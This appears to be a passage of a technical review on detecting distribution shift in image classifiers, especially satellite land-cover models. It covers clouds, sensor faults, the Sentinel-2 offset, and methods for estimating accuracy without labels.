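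All these shifts are near when judged by data source, so the results cannot show whether near shifts are harder to detect than far ones. The label "near" is also open to dispute. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which Ekim also co-authored, calls a distinctly different region a far shift. Under that definition, a move from Nepal to the American Midwest would probably be far.

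### Conflicting averages

The averages in the published paper do not match its individual results. The ten withheld classes in the table above have a mean AUROC of 0.88, and the seven covariate shifts have a mean of 0.95. The paper's summary table gives 0.95 and 0.98, both higher than the oracle's means of 0.91 and 0.96, which Ekim and colleagues treat as an upper limit.

The difference affects how TARDIS compares with other detectors. In the summary table, TARDIS has the best AUROC of the six methods on both kinds of shift. With a mean AUROC of 0.88 on new classes, it would rank fifth, behind the plain softmax score at 0.90. On covariate shifts, it would be about level with the best other method.

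The choice of layer might explain the conflict. In the supplement by Ekim and colleagues, the oracle's FPR95 on EuroSAT averaged 0.30 at the first layer tested and 0.06 at one of the middle layers. The individual results in the main paper average 0.28, so they may come from an early layer, while the summary may come from better-performing layers. For highways, the FPR95 was 0.83 at the first layer and 0.08 at that middle layer. If this explanation is right, highways are much easier to detect than an AUROC of 0.56 suggests.

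But an operator may not know which layer to use. On the split between western and eastern Europe, FPR95 ranged from 0.09 to 0.77 across ten layers. Ekim and colleagues chose the best layer for each experiment using the true labels, which are missing in deployment. For their global run, they picked a middle layer because middle layers had often done well.

### A global run on Fields of the World

Fields of the World is a dataset of about 70,000 satellite image pairs for training models to outline farm fields. It covers 24 regions in Europe, Africa, Asia and South America. Each pair shows the same place in planting season and in harvest season. Ekim and colleagues took 500 training samples from this dataset, 1,200 new samples from random places on land, and a model trained on the dataset.

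TARDIS flagged deserts and polar areas most often, including the Sahara, inland Australia, Patagonia and Iceland's glaciers. Ekim and colleagues think this is because the training data mostly show moderately moist farmland. The explanation is plausible, but there were no true labels to check the flags against. A flag also does not mean that the model is wrong, since a model that marks everything in the Sahara as background is usually right.

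Some flags could also come from the choice of dates. Planting images for the Northern Hemisphere had to be taken between April and June. In northern India, where the wheat season runs from November to April, many of these images would show fields after the harvest.

The number of clusters is also unclear. The main paper sets it at 0.3 × 1,200, or 360, while the supplement gives 150. With 30% of the images set aside, clusters would average about three images in the first case and eight in the second. Even without a shift, a random group of three would contain no known image about 35% of the time, compared with 6% for a group of eight. Using 360 clusters could therefore produce many more false surrogate labels, although the logistic regression might smooth some of them out.

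Ekim and colleagues then asked whether the detector's scores were related to the model's accuracy. For each of 21 countries and regions in the dataset, they compared the model's F1 score with the skewness of the detector's outputs. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. If a share $q$ of the outputs is 1 ("shifted") and the rest are 0 ("normal"), the skewness is

$$\frac{1 - 2q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

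Skewness is 9.8 when the detector flags 1% of the images, 0 when it flags half, and −9.8 when it flags 99%. High skewness therefore means that the detector classifies nearly every image as normal. The paper interprets high skewness as confidence in either direction, but skewness would be very low for a country where the detector confidently flagged almost every image.

Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam had both low skewness and poor accuracy. Across all 21 places, however, a linear fit on skewness explained only 16% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.16$, a correlation of 0.4). With so few places, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

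A country-level correlation also cannot show that the flagged images are the ones the model gets wrong, or that the shift caused the errors. For example, small, irregular fields could cause the detector to flag a country's images and also make its field boundaries hard to draw. *Drift ≠ Error*, a 2026 study that tracks feature distances for a model of canola yields in Canada, distinguishes drift from error in its title. To test the link properly, researchers would need to leave whole countries out of training and compare the detector's score with the model's accuracy on each image.

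## How well are clouds, sensor faults and new sensors detected?

Detection depends mostly on whether the detector was trained on examples of the fault. In a test on real clouds, scores computed from a classifier's outputs separated cloudy images from clear ones in only about two thirds of cases. Detectors trained on a pool that included damaged images did much better on simulated faults, and one separated faulty images from normal ones perfectly. For a simulated change of sensor, results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, depending on the detector's training examples.

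### What each fault does to the pixels

A satellite camera measures reflectance, the share of sunlight that a surface sends back. Healthy crops reflect little red light ($R$) and a lot of near-infrared light ($N$), and the greenness index NDVI compares the two:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{N - R}{N + R}$$

The table shows the effect of simplified faults on one invented wheat field. The clouds reflect 60% of the light in both bands. Under thin cloud, each pixel is 60% field and 40% cloud. The shadow removes 80% of the light.

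| Condition | Red | Near-infrared | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Thin cloud | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Thick cloud | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cloud shadow | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Missing stripe | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Constant of 0.10 added to every pixel | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Thin cloud leaves the outline of the field visible but makes a dense crop look sparse. The shadow leaves NDVI unchanged here, but the field becomes as dark as water. (Real shadows also turn bluish, because light from the sky still reaches them.)

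Thick cloud hides the ground completely and fits the definition of covariate shift poorly. If the label describes the ground, a model with only that image can do no better than guess from how common each land-cover class is, but if the label describes what the image shows, "cloud" is a new class and the shift is semantic.

The best-known case of missing stripes is the American satellite Landsat 7. In May 2003, the part that compensated for its forward motion as the mirror scanned from side to side failed. From then on, its images had wedge-shaped gaps that widened towards the edges and removed about 22% of each scene. Counting empty pixels is enough to find such gaps, but a classifier may receive those pixels as extreme values. If red reflectance in the training images has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns a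 zero into −2.5.

Random noise changes every pixel but hardly affects the average pixel value. It increases the differences between neighbouring pixels, which can be estimated from the 4,096 pixels in a EuroSAT image. But towns and orchards also produce large differences, so the same amount of noise is easier to detect over a lake than over a suburb.

### The Sentinel-2 offset of 2022

A change in software on the ground can shift every image even though the satellite works perfectly. Sentinel-2 files store reflectance as whole numbers. Under the old processing, as the forum thread *Sentinel-2 processing baseline 4 changes* explains, the stored number was 10,000 times the reflectance. On 25 January 2022 the European Space Agency (ESA) began adding 1,000 to it, so the conversion became

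$$\text{reflectance} = \frac{\text{stored value} - 1000}{10\,000}$$

A post on ESA's user forum, *[INFO] Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*, explains why the offset was added. Noise can push the measured value of a very dark surface below zero, and the old software replaced such values with the lowest number allowed, which lost information. The offset makes it possible to store them.

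Suppose a model divides stored values by 3,000 to scale its inputs. A surface with a reflectance of 0.05 used to have a stored value of 500, which reached the model as 0.17. The same surface now has a stored value of 1,500, which reaches the model as 0.50. The offset also affects ratios such as NDVI. The last row of the table shows that the same offset, expressed as reflectance, reduces the wheat field's NDVI from 0.80 to 0.57. Dark surfaces change most in relative terms. A lake's stored value goes from 200 to 1,200, six times the old value, while bright sand's goes from 4,000 to 5,000.

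ESA postponed the update to January 2022 to give users more time to adapt their software, and Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* warned of a high risk to processing streams. In *Harmonization status for L1C and L2A on AWS* (2024), a user was still asking whether to subtract 1,000 from every band. Some of the values were below 1,000, so the subtraction gave negative reflectances. The user thought these must be wrong, but the offset was designed to preserve negative values.

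Whether this shift reached a model depended on where its operator got the images, even for the same scene. The data service Sentinel Hub corrected for the change when users requested reflectance, according to its notice *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat*. The raw files on Amazon's servers were not corrected.

The offset is a near shift by data source, since the satellite is the same, but it could be far in feature space. It should also be easy to detect in a batch, because every image moves by the same amount in the same direction, and the file records the offset. If the software subtracts each image's average before passing the image to the model, the offset cancels and the model receives the same input as before, so the offset would not need to be detected.

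### How clouds mislead a classifier

Gawlikowski, Ebel and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of real clouds in *Explaining the Effects of Clouds on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*. They trained five networks to classify clear Sentinel-2 images from around the world into ten types of land cover. They then tested the networks on pairs of images, one clear and one possibly cloudy, taken of the same place in the same season so that the ground was nearly the same in both.

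The networks' accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 61% to 75% on the clear images and 26% to 32% on the cloudy ones. It fell as cloud cover increased, but their confidence stayed high. Many of the test images were almost entirely cloud, so a large loss of accuracy was unavoidable, but a well-calibrated classifier would have become less confident and spread its probability over many classes.

The ResNet-50 often mislabelled cloudy images of forest and grassland as cropland. The share of forest images it labelled correctly fell from 76% to 24%, and the share it labelled as cropland rose from 1% to 25%. It labelled 48% of the cloudy grassland images as cropland, twice the share it labelled correctly.

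To see which parts of an image led to a label, Gawlikowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map. A convolutional network computes many feature maps $A_k$, each a grid of $H \times W$ activations. For a class $c$ with logit $f_c$, Grad-CAM measures how strongly each map influences the logit, averages this over the grid, and adds up the maps with these weights:

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{k,ij}}, \qquad M_c = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}A_k\right)$$

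Large values in $M_c$ mark the places that count in favour of class $c$. The heat maps suggested four ways in which clouds cause errors:

- Clouds covered 77% of an image of water but left a few buildings visible at the edge. The network labelled it urban with 86% confidence, nearly as high as the 90% it had given the correct label on the clear image.
- Clouds covered only 19% of an image of cropland, but their shadows made most of the rest dark and uniform. The network labelled it water.
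- Small clouds and their shadows gave a plain stretch of grassland more contrast, and the network labelled it cropland.
- A thin, even layer of cloud covered a whole savanna image and blurred its details. The network labelled it water.

These examples are hand-picked, but some match common errors in the full results, such as confusing grassland with cropland. In many of the heat maps, the network responded most to the clouds, their shadows, or the edges between the two.

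### Can the outputs reveal a cloud?

Gawlikowski and colleagues also tested whether the networks' outputs could separate images with at least 10% cloud from their clear counterparts. They tried five scores, including the largest softmax probability and the entropy of the probabilities. Even the best combination of network and score separated them in only about two thirds of cases.

They point out that perfect separation was unrealistic because some images had only a little cloud or only thin cloud. That cannot be the main reason the separation was imperfect, because they found much the same result when they raised the minimum cloud cover, even to 100%.

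One of the five scores, called the precision, is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. With $T = 1$, this is closely related to the energy score described earlier:

$$\alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} = e^{-E(x)}$$

The two scores always rank images in the same order, so this also tested the energy score on real clouds. According to the paper, the results for the precision and the largest probability showed overconfidence particularly clearly.

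The images contained enough information for better cloud detection, since the networks received every Sentinel-2 band, including those that carry information about the atmosphere. But the networks were trained only on clear images, so nothing in their training required them to learn what a cloud looks like. The test did not include detectors that use distances in feature space, such as Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detectors, which might have caught more of the clouds.

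### Dedicated cloud masks

A cloud mask is a program that labels each pixel of an image as cloud or clear. Most operators use one before running any other model. Ekim and colleagues, for example, kept only scenes with less than 10% cloud for the global run of TARDIS. A widely used mask for Sentinel-2, s2cloudless, was trained on examples of cloudy and clear pixels. This gives it a large advantage over a general detector, which must recognise clouds without having been given any examples of them. The mask also shows where the cloud is, so an operator can keep the rest of the image.

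The cloud study cannot show how large this advantage is, because it used s2cloudless to determine how cloudy each image was. The mask would score perfectly on those data because it would be compared with its own output.

The study cites an evaluation in which the mask's two kinds of error, missed clouds and false alarms, balanced to within 10%. A mask can be this well balanced and still get more than 10% of pixels wrong. For example, a mask that misses 200 of 1,000 cloudy pixels and wrongly flags 210 of 1,000 clear ones gets about a fifth of the pixels wrong.

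Cloud masks are less reliable over surfaces that resemble clouds, such as snow, bright sand and white roofs. Thin cloud is also difficult to mask because it fades out gradually, so two good masks can place its edge differently. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that masks differ in sensitivity and that using a different mask might have changed their results.

A mask that detects only clouds also misses their shadows. In the cropland example above, it would have reported 19% cloud, although the shadows caused the error. Some processing software tests for shadows separately, but dark water and steep, shaded slopes can look much like cloud shadows.

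The percentage of cloud in a scene can also be misleading, because a scene that passes a 10% limit can still contain many images that show nothing but cloud. A Sentinel-2 scene is about 110 km on each side, while a EuroSAT image is 640 m on each side. If cloud covers 5% of the scene, that is roughly 600 km², enough to cover nearly 1,500 EuroSAT images completely.

A cloud mask does not check for other faults, and those faults can make the mask wrong. If an operator forgets to subtract the Sentinel-2 offset, the reflectance of every surface appears 0.10 too high, and the mask could classify pale soil as cloud.

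### Simulated damage in EuroSAT

Gabetni and colleagues included satellite images in their 2026 tests of covariate-shift detection. One shifted set, EuroSAT-C, consists of EuroSAT test images with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, each at several strengths. The other, EuroSAT-D, contains new pictures from an image generator trained on EuroSAT. The researchers kept only the pictures that a classifier assigned to the intended land type with more than 70% confidence.

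EuroSAT-D is classed as near shift and EuroSAT-C as far shift, so the damaged images in EuroSAT-C should have been easier to detect. The table gives the AUROC for each method. All the methods except the last learned from 1,000 images known to be normal and an unlabelled pool of 2,000 images, half of which were shifted.

| Method | EuroSAT-D ("near") | EuroSAT-C ("far") |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour labelling | 0.59 | 0.81 |
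| DC-PU | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| saPU | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| LaGAM | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Dist-PU | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| S-PUNA without its final network | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| S-PUNA | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Network trained on labelled examples | 0.999 | 1.00 |

The damaged images were the harder set to detect for four of the methods. When detecting 95% of them, Dist-PU also flagged half of the undamaged images, while S-PUNA, which finds the shifted images in the pool a few at a time, flagged no undamaged images.

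One possible reason is that EuroSAT-C contains many kinds of damage. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so the two probably move an image in different directions in feature space. The generated pictures all come from one generator and may share a single flaw that a method could learn quickly. The labels "near" and "far" are not supported by distances for either set, so the result is only weak evidence against the rule that far shifts are easier to detect. It does show that a shift's label is a poor guide to how a particular method will perform.

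S-PUNA's perfect score may overstate how well it detects damage. The tests covered each strength of damage separately, so an average of 1.00 means that even the mildest damage was always detectable. That would be surprising for slight haze over a field that already looks pale. If the damaged images were also resized or compressed an extra time, the detector may have detected that processing rather than the damage, as it may have done with ImageNet-V2.

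The result also provides little evidence about real clouds. The description of EuroSAT-C doesn't mention cloud shadows, which caused some of the most confident mistakes in the cloud study. S-PUNA also needs a pool with many shifted images, so it is unsuitable for a camera that has only just failed. The comparison on EuroSAT did not include softmax, energy or Mahalanobis scores, so it gives no indication of how well a detector without such a pool would do.

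### Why a detector may overlook an obvious mark

Some faults affect only a small part of an image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a mark is often harder to detect the more it stands out. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

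For their main test, they trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detection methods on photographs with ink or a colour chart. They counted red ink as similar to the lesions, which are reddish brown, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. They divided the colour charts in the same way.

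Most methods did better on the similar colours. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. For the 17 methods based on features from inside the network, the score fell by an average of 7.1 points from similar to dissimilar colours. It fell by an average of 1.5 points for the 13 "confidence-based" methods, which mainly use the network's outputs.

These averages hide a large difference between ink and charts. The next table averages the individual results within each group of methods.

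| Methods | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Chart, similar | Chart, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Confidence-based | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Both the feature-based and the confidence-based methods lost only about 2 points on colour charts. The feature-based methods' larger average loss comes almost entirely from ink, where they lost 12 points. They were still much better than the confidence-based methods at detecting charts of any colour, so this loss is no reason to abandon them. All these figures use each method's best settings, which an operator could not have identified without examples of the fault.

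Red ink might be easier to detect for some other reason, such as where doctors tend to draw with it. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts digitally, and most methods still did better on the colours that resembled lesions. Their most convincing test used chest X-rays and a classifier for enlarged hearts. The heart normally appears bright, and the Mahalanobis distance detected small bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the heart in all the images and trained new networks, the dark squares became easier to detect. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the features the networks had learned.

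An overlooked mark can still do harm. Purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance is not very sensitive to changes in directions where normal images already vary a lot. If a change of colour mainly moves an image in those directions, even a striking colour adds little to the score. To check this, they measured how well each direction separated similar from dissimilar artefacts. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

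This led to a partial remedy. They took the five directions that best separated the two groups, collected them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and removed them from every feature vector $z$:

$$z_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,z$$

They chose the directions using colour charts and then tested the result on ink. Removing them noticeably narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink for several feature-based methods. However, this requires examples of artefacts in both groups of colours, which an operator may not have. It is also unclear why it works for the Mahalanobis distance, which already gives little weight to high-variance directions and so should not change much when a few are removed. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, narrowing the gap for some methods and widening it for others. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

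The study tested skin photographs, X-rays and pictures of industrial parts, but not satellite images. A similar effect is possible there, for example if a classifier that detects green fields did not respond to a small grey artefact. However, a lesion classifier detects a single object, while a land-cover label often depends on the whole image. In the cloud study, the correct label for the water scene depended on the entire water surface. The network also often responded strongly to the clouds but gave the wrong label, so it did not miss them in the same sense.

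### A change of sensor

A new satellite can differ from the old one in resolution, the exact colours it records and image noise. Most Landsat bands used for land cover have pixels 30 metres wide, compared with 10 metres for the sharpest Sentinel-2 bands. The median field in the Indian crop data described earlier covers about 15 Sentinel-2 pixels but fewer than two Landsat pixels, so a model that relies on the shapes of such fields would get almost no shape information from Landsat images.

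Gawlikowski, the lead author of the cloud study, and colleagues used colour bands to imitate a change of sensor in an early study of detection under this kind of shift, *Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They trained a classifier on one band, such as red, and gave it images in a second band as examples of shifted data. They then tested whether it could detect images in the third band.

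Their network is a Dirichlet prior network. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, while this one describes a whole distribution over possible sets. It computes a positive number $\alpha_k = e^{f_k}$ for each class, and the probabilities follow as

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

Suppose the numbers for one image are 98, 1 and 1, and those for another are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both images have the same class probabilities, but the total $\alpha_0$ is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. Training pushes the total up for normal images and down for the shifted examples, so a low total indicates an unfamiliar image.

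The table gives the AUROC on small Sentinel-2 images of cities and their surroundings. Mutual information is a score that rises when the network's prediction is uncertain because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because two classes look alike.

| Normal band | Shifted band in training | New band in the test | Largest probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Blue | 0.92 | 0.96 |
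| Red | Blue | Green | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Blue | Green | Red | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Blue | Red | Green | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Green | Red | Blue | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Green | Blue | Red | 0.43 | 0.27 |

When red or blue was the normal band, detection worked best if the training examples were green. Green lies between the other two in wavelength, so a network that has learned to flag green will probably flag the band beyond it as well.

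When green was the normal band, the detector failed, and mutual information did much worse than guessing. This is probably because red and blue lie on opposite sides of green. A network trained to flag a change towards red may rate a change towards blue as even more normal than green. Gawlikowski et al. call the method's performance satisfactory in all their settings, but these two results do not support that. A detector trained on images from one unfamiliar sensor could therefore do worse than guessing on images from another.

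Detection was poor without shifted examples in training. A related network trained only on normal images scored between 0.37 and 0.60 on the same six tests, with its largest probability as the detection score.

A larger change was easier to detect in another test, where the normal data were detailed aerial photographs. When the network trained with a second aerial collection as its shifted examples, it separated Sentinel-2 images from the normal ones perfectly. When it trained with Sentinel-2 images as the shifted examples instead, it detected the second aerial collection with an AUROC of 0.90 using the largest probability. This fits the expectation that shifts are easier to detect when they are far by data source, although the collections also differ in their classes and locations.

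A single band only roughly represents a new satellite. Real sensors record several bands at once, and two satellites that both record red, green and blue may differ much less than red differs from blue. The test also used bands from the same camera at the same moment, so it left out differences in resolution, noise and time of day.

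## How should an operator respond to near and to far shifts?

When an input lies far from the training data in feature space, the model's label for it is usually worthless. The operator should reject the input, send it to a person or switch to another model. When the shifted inputs lie near the training data, most of the model's labels are still right, but the operator can't tell which inputs the shift has caused it to mislabel, so rejecting single inputs does little good. The operator has to estimate how much the error rate has risen, which takes many inputs and usually some true labels.

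### What rejection can achieve

Suppose a land-cover model labels 10,000 images a day, of which 9,500 are normal and 500 are shifted. It is right on 90% of the normal images, so it makes 950 mistakes on them. A perfect detector would reject exactly the 500 shifted images.

| Accuracy on the shifted images | Mistakes removed | Correct labels lost | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (a typical far shift) | 490 | 10 | 950 |
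| 80% (a typical near shift) | 100 | 400 | 950 |

Rejecting shifted images removes about a third of all mistakes in the far case and discards almost no correct labels. In the near case, it removes less than a tenth of mistakes and discards four correct labels for every wrong one. If the shift affects every image, as a new season does, the operator would have to reject them all, and the model would label nothing.

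Distance alone does not determine whether an operator should reject inputs, though. ImageNet-R is far from ImageNet by feature distance, yet the best classifier that Averly and Chao tested labelled most of the images correctly, while an older network mislabelled most of them. This is a good reason to switch models before rejecting any inputs.

An operator also cannot rely on the model's confidence to pick out far inputs, since networks can give wrong answers with high confidence on clouds and new classes. Checks that don't use the model, such as counting empty pixels, are safer where they exist.

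Some shifts do no harm. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects seen from one side and tested it on the same objects seen from the other. Their tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They even found a shift, also harmless, between the standard training and test sets of the MNIST digits, where the training sixes lean slightly to the right.

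### How many alarms are right?

Real detectors also flag normal images. If a share $\pi$ of the images is shifted, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the shifted images and a share $f$ of the normal ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the table, 500 of the day's 10,000 images are again shifted, and the detector catches 475 of them.

| Normal images flagged | False alarms | All alarms | Alarms that are right |
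|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 8,835 | 9,310 | 5% |
| 10% | 950 | 1,425 | 33% |
| 1% | 95 | 570 | 83% |

The top row is realistic for a near shift, since all 14 post-hoc detectors that Gabetni and colleagues tested on ImageNet-V2 did about this badly. Its alarms are right only as often as random picks would be, since 5% of all the images are shifted. At 30 seconds an image, checking the alarms would take 78 hours of work a day for the top row and 12 for the middle row.

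Rarer shifts make this worse. If only 10 of the 10,000 images were shifted, and the detector flagged 10% of normal images, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct. Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of normal and shifted images, so their results don't show this problem. Before the detector sends anyone alerts, an operator should measure $f$ by running it on images known to be normal.

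### Testing a batch for any change

A small shift that is invisible in one image can show up in a large batch. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues compared many such tests on small images, and the best one used the classifier's own outputs:

1. Run the classifier on a batch of normal images and a batch of new ones, and record the probability it gives to each of the $K$ classes.
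2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities. If $F(z)$ is the share of normal images with a value up to $z$, and $G(z)$ the share of new ones, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$Z = \sup_z |F(z) - G(z)|$$

3. Compute how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Raise an alarm if the answer for any class is below $\alpha/K$.

With ten classes and $\alpha$ = 5%, the p-value for at least one class has to fall below 0.5% for the test to report a shift. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of classes, $K$, keeps the chance of a false alarm for the whole batch at 5% or less. The next table shows how often the test detected shifts of three strengths. Strength means how much noise or distortion the researchers added, or how much they changed the mix of classes.

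| Strength | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

These averages include batches in which only some of the images had changed. When a tenth of the images had changed, the test detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000.

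More recent results for this kind of test are just as uneven. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) included a version of it in its comparison. With 50 images, the test detected a change of hospital in microscope slides 87% of the time, but it detected CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, only 12% of the time.

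The test assumes that the images in a batch are independent, but 400 pieces of one satellite scene are not. It also assumes that the reference batch covers the full range of normal conditions. An operator who compares October's images with July's will get an alarm every year, so the reference should come from the same season in earlier years.

An alarm doesn't show whether the model has got worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then asking people to label the images it most confidently classifies as new. If the model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. They found that this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling every image. But these are the most unusual images in the batch, so the model could easily do better on the rest.

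### Alarms only for harmful changes

Newer methods are designed not to raise an alarm when a shift is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, is based on the idea that many different models fit the training data about equally well. Those models give similar labels to familiar inputs but differ on inputs whose labels the training data doesn't determine.

D3M trains only one network, which outputs a range of plausible logits for each input, and then draws many alternative sets of labels from that range. For each batch of inputs, it finds the draw that differs most from the network's usual answers and records the share of labels that differ. Repeating this on many normal batches shows how much disagreement is normal. In use, D3M raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch is higher than, say, 90% of the values recorded on normal batches.

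The table gives the detection rate with 50 inputs for three shifts known to lower accuracy. The heart-disease data come from different hospitals.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Hospital slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron also measures disagreement. It beats D3M on two of the three shifts, but it needs the original training data and must retrain models while in use, which a hospital may not be able to allow. D3M's results varied a lot between runs. With 20 heart patients, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, and it did better with ten patients.

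Nguyen and colleagues studied a harmless shift in hospital records. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using patients admitted before 2018, and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly dropped, and D3M raised few alarms, while several other methods raised more. When they instead trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance dropped clearly and every method raised an alarm.

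*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a simpler remedy for models of tabular data, which is to raise an alarm only when the data have changed and the model's confidence has also dropped. Adding the confidence requirement increased the share of harmless shifts that triggered no alarm from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. The exception was a set of bank-marketing records, where confidence collapsed although the shift was harmless, and the combined detector avoided a false alarm only 23% of the time. The more dangerous error is to miss a harmful shift, which happens when an overconfident model's confidence does not drop.

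D3M's guarantees assume that the labelling rule has not changed, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If farmers in a region replaced wheat with another crop that looks identical in a single image, the distribution of the images would stay the same, and so would the distribution of anything computed from the images alone. The model could be wrong on every field, and no method without labels would detect it. More generally, as *When to Trust a PFN* points out, accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the model makes mistakes, and finding those regions requires labels.

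### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate accuracy directly instead of raising an alarm. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, which is usually too high. A better one, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled images from the training distribution to choose a cut-off. If the model is right on 80% of those images, the cut-off is the confidence that 80% of them exceed. If 65% of a new batch exceeds that cut-off, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

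A single cut-off works badly when some classes are rare, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a separate correction for each predicted class, using their tool MOVAL. They tested it on 197 shifts in photographs and skin images, and measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points.

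| Method | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average overconfidence | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Rescale the logits | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Confidence cut-off | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Rescale, then apply a cut-off | 4.5 | 2.9 |

An accuracy estimate with an error of 3 points is good enough to detect a serious failure but not to confirm a 2-point drop. Estimates of other measures were much worse even with separate corrections, with an average error of 14 points for the F1 score and 27 for precision. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes, the accuracy estimate was off by 27 points with a single correction and 22 with separate ones. A crop model could be given similar data in a district that specialises in a crop the training data barely covered.

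*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are weak because they evaluate a model using only its own outputs, which a shift can bias. It adds a general-purpose foundation model as a second source of evidence. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but not with the lookalike crop, which both models would get wrong.

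Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, tested a related method on satellite images, using the land-use task from *WILDS*. They took 12 numbers from the classifier's outputs, such as the top probability and the energy, and trained a logistic regression to predict from them whether each label is correct. Averaging its predictions over a batch gives an estimated accuracy, $\mu_{\text{new}}$, to compare with the estimate for ordinary test images, $\mu_{\text{test}}$. The usual statistical test would presume that nothing had changed. Theirs presumes that accuracy has dropped by more than a margin $m$, and approves the batch only if the data contradict this:

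$$H_0:\ \mu_{\text{new}} < \mu_{\text{test}} - m$$

With too little data, the verdict is then "inconclusive" instead of a false reassurance. With $m = 0$, the filter never approved a batch on which accuracy was more than 3 points lower, in about 8,400 such trials. However, the nearly 29,000 trials in the whole experiment reused the same 46 batches of images and three trained models, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent trials would be. The filter also did not approve some batches on which the model had done slightly better.

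The guarantee on its error rate holds only if the predicted chances of being correct are accurate on the new data, which Pouget and colleagues say is impossible to ensure without assumptions about the shift. They also exclude changes in the mix of classes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same, and that researchers have mostly studied them under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In practice, a change in the population and a fault in the data can occur together.

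### Labelled audits by region and season

Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample from time to time and using it to correct the margin. If $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, the corrected margin is

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the operator tolerates a 5-point drop in accuracy. The filter overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test images and, according to the new labels, by 8 points in a new region. The corrected margin is 5 + 1 − 8 = −2 points, so the filter should approve that region only if its estimate there is at least 2 points higher than on the test images.

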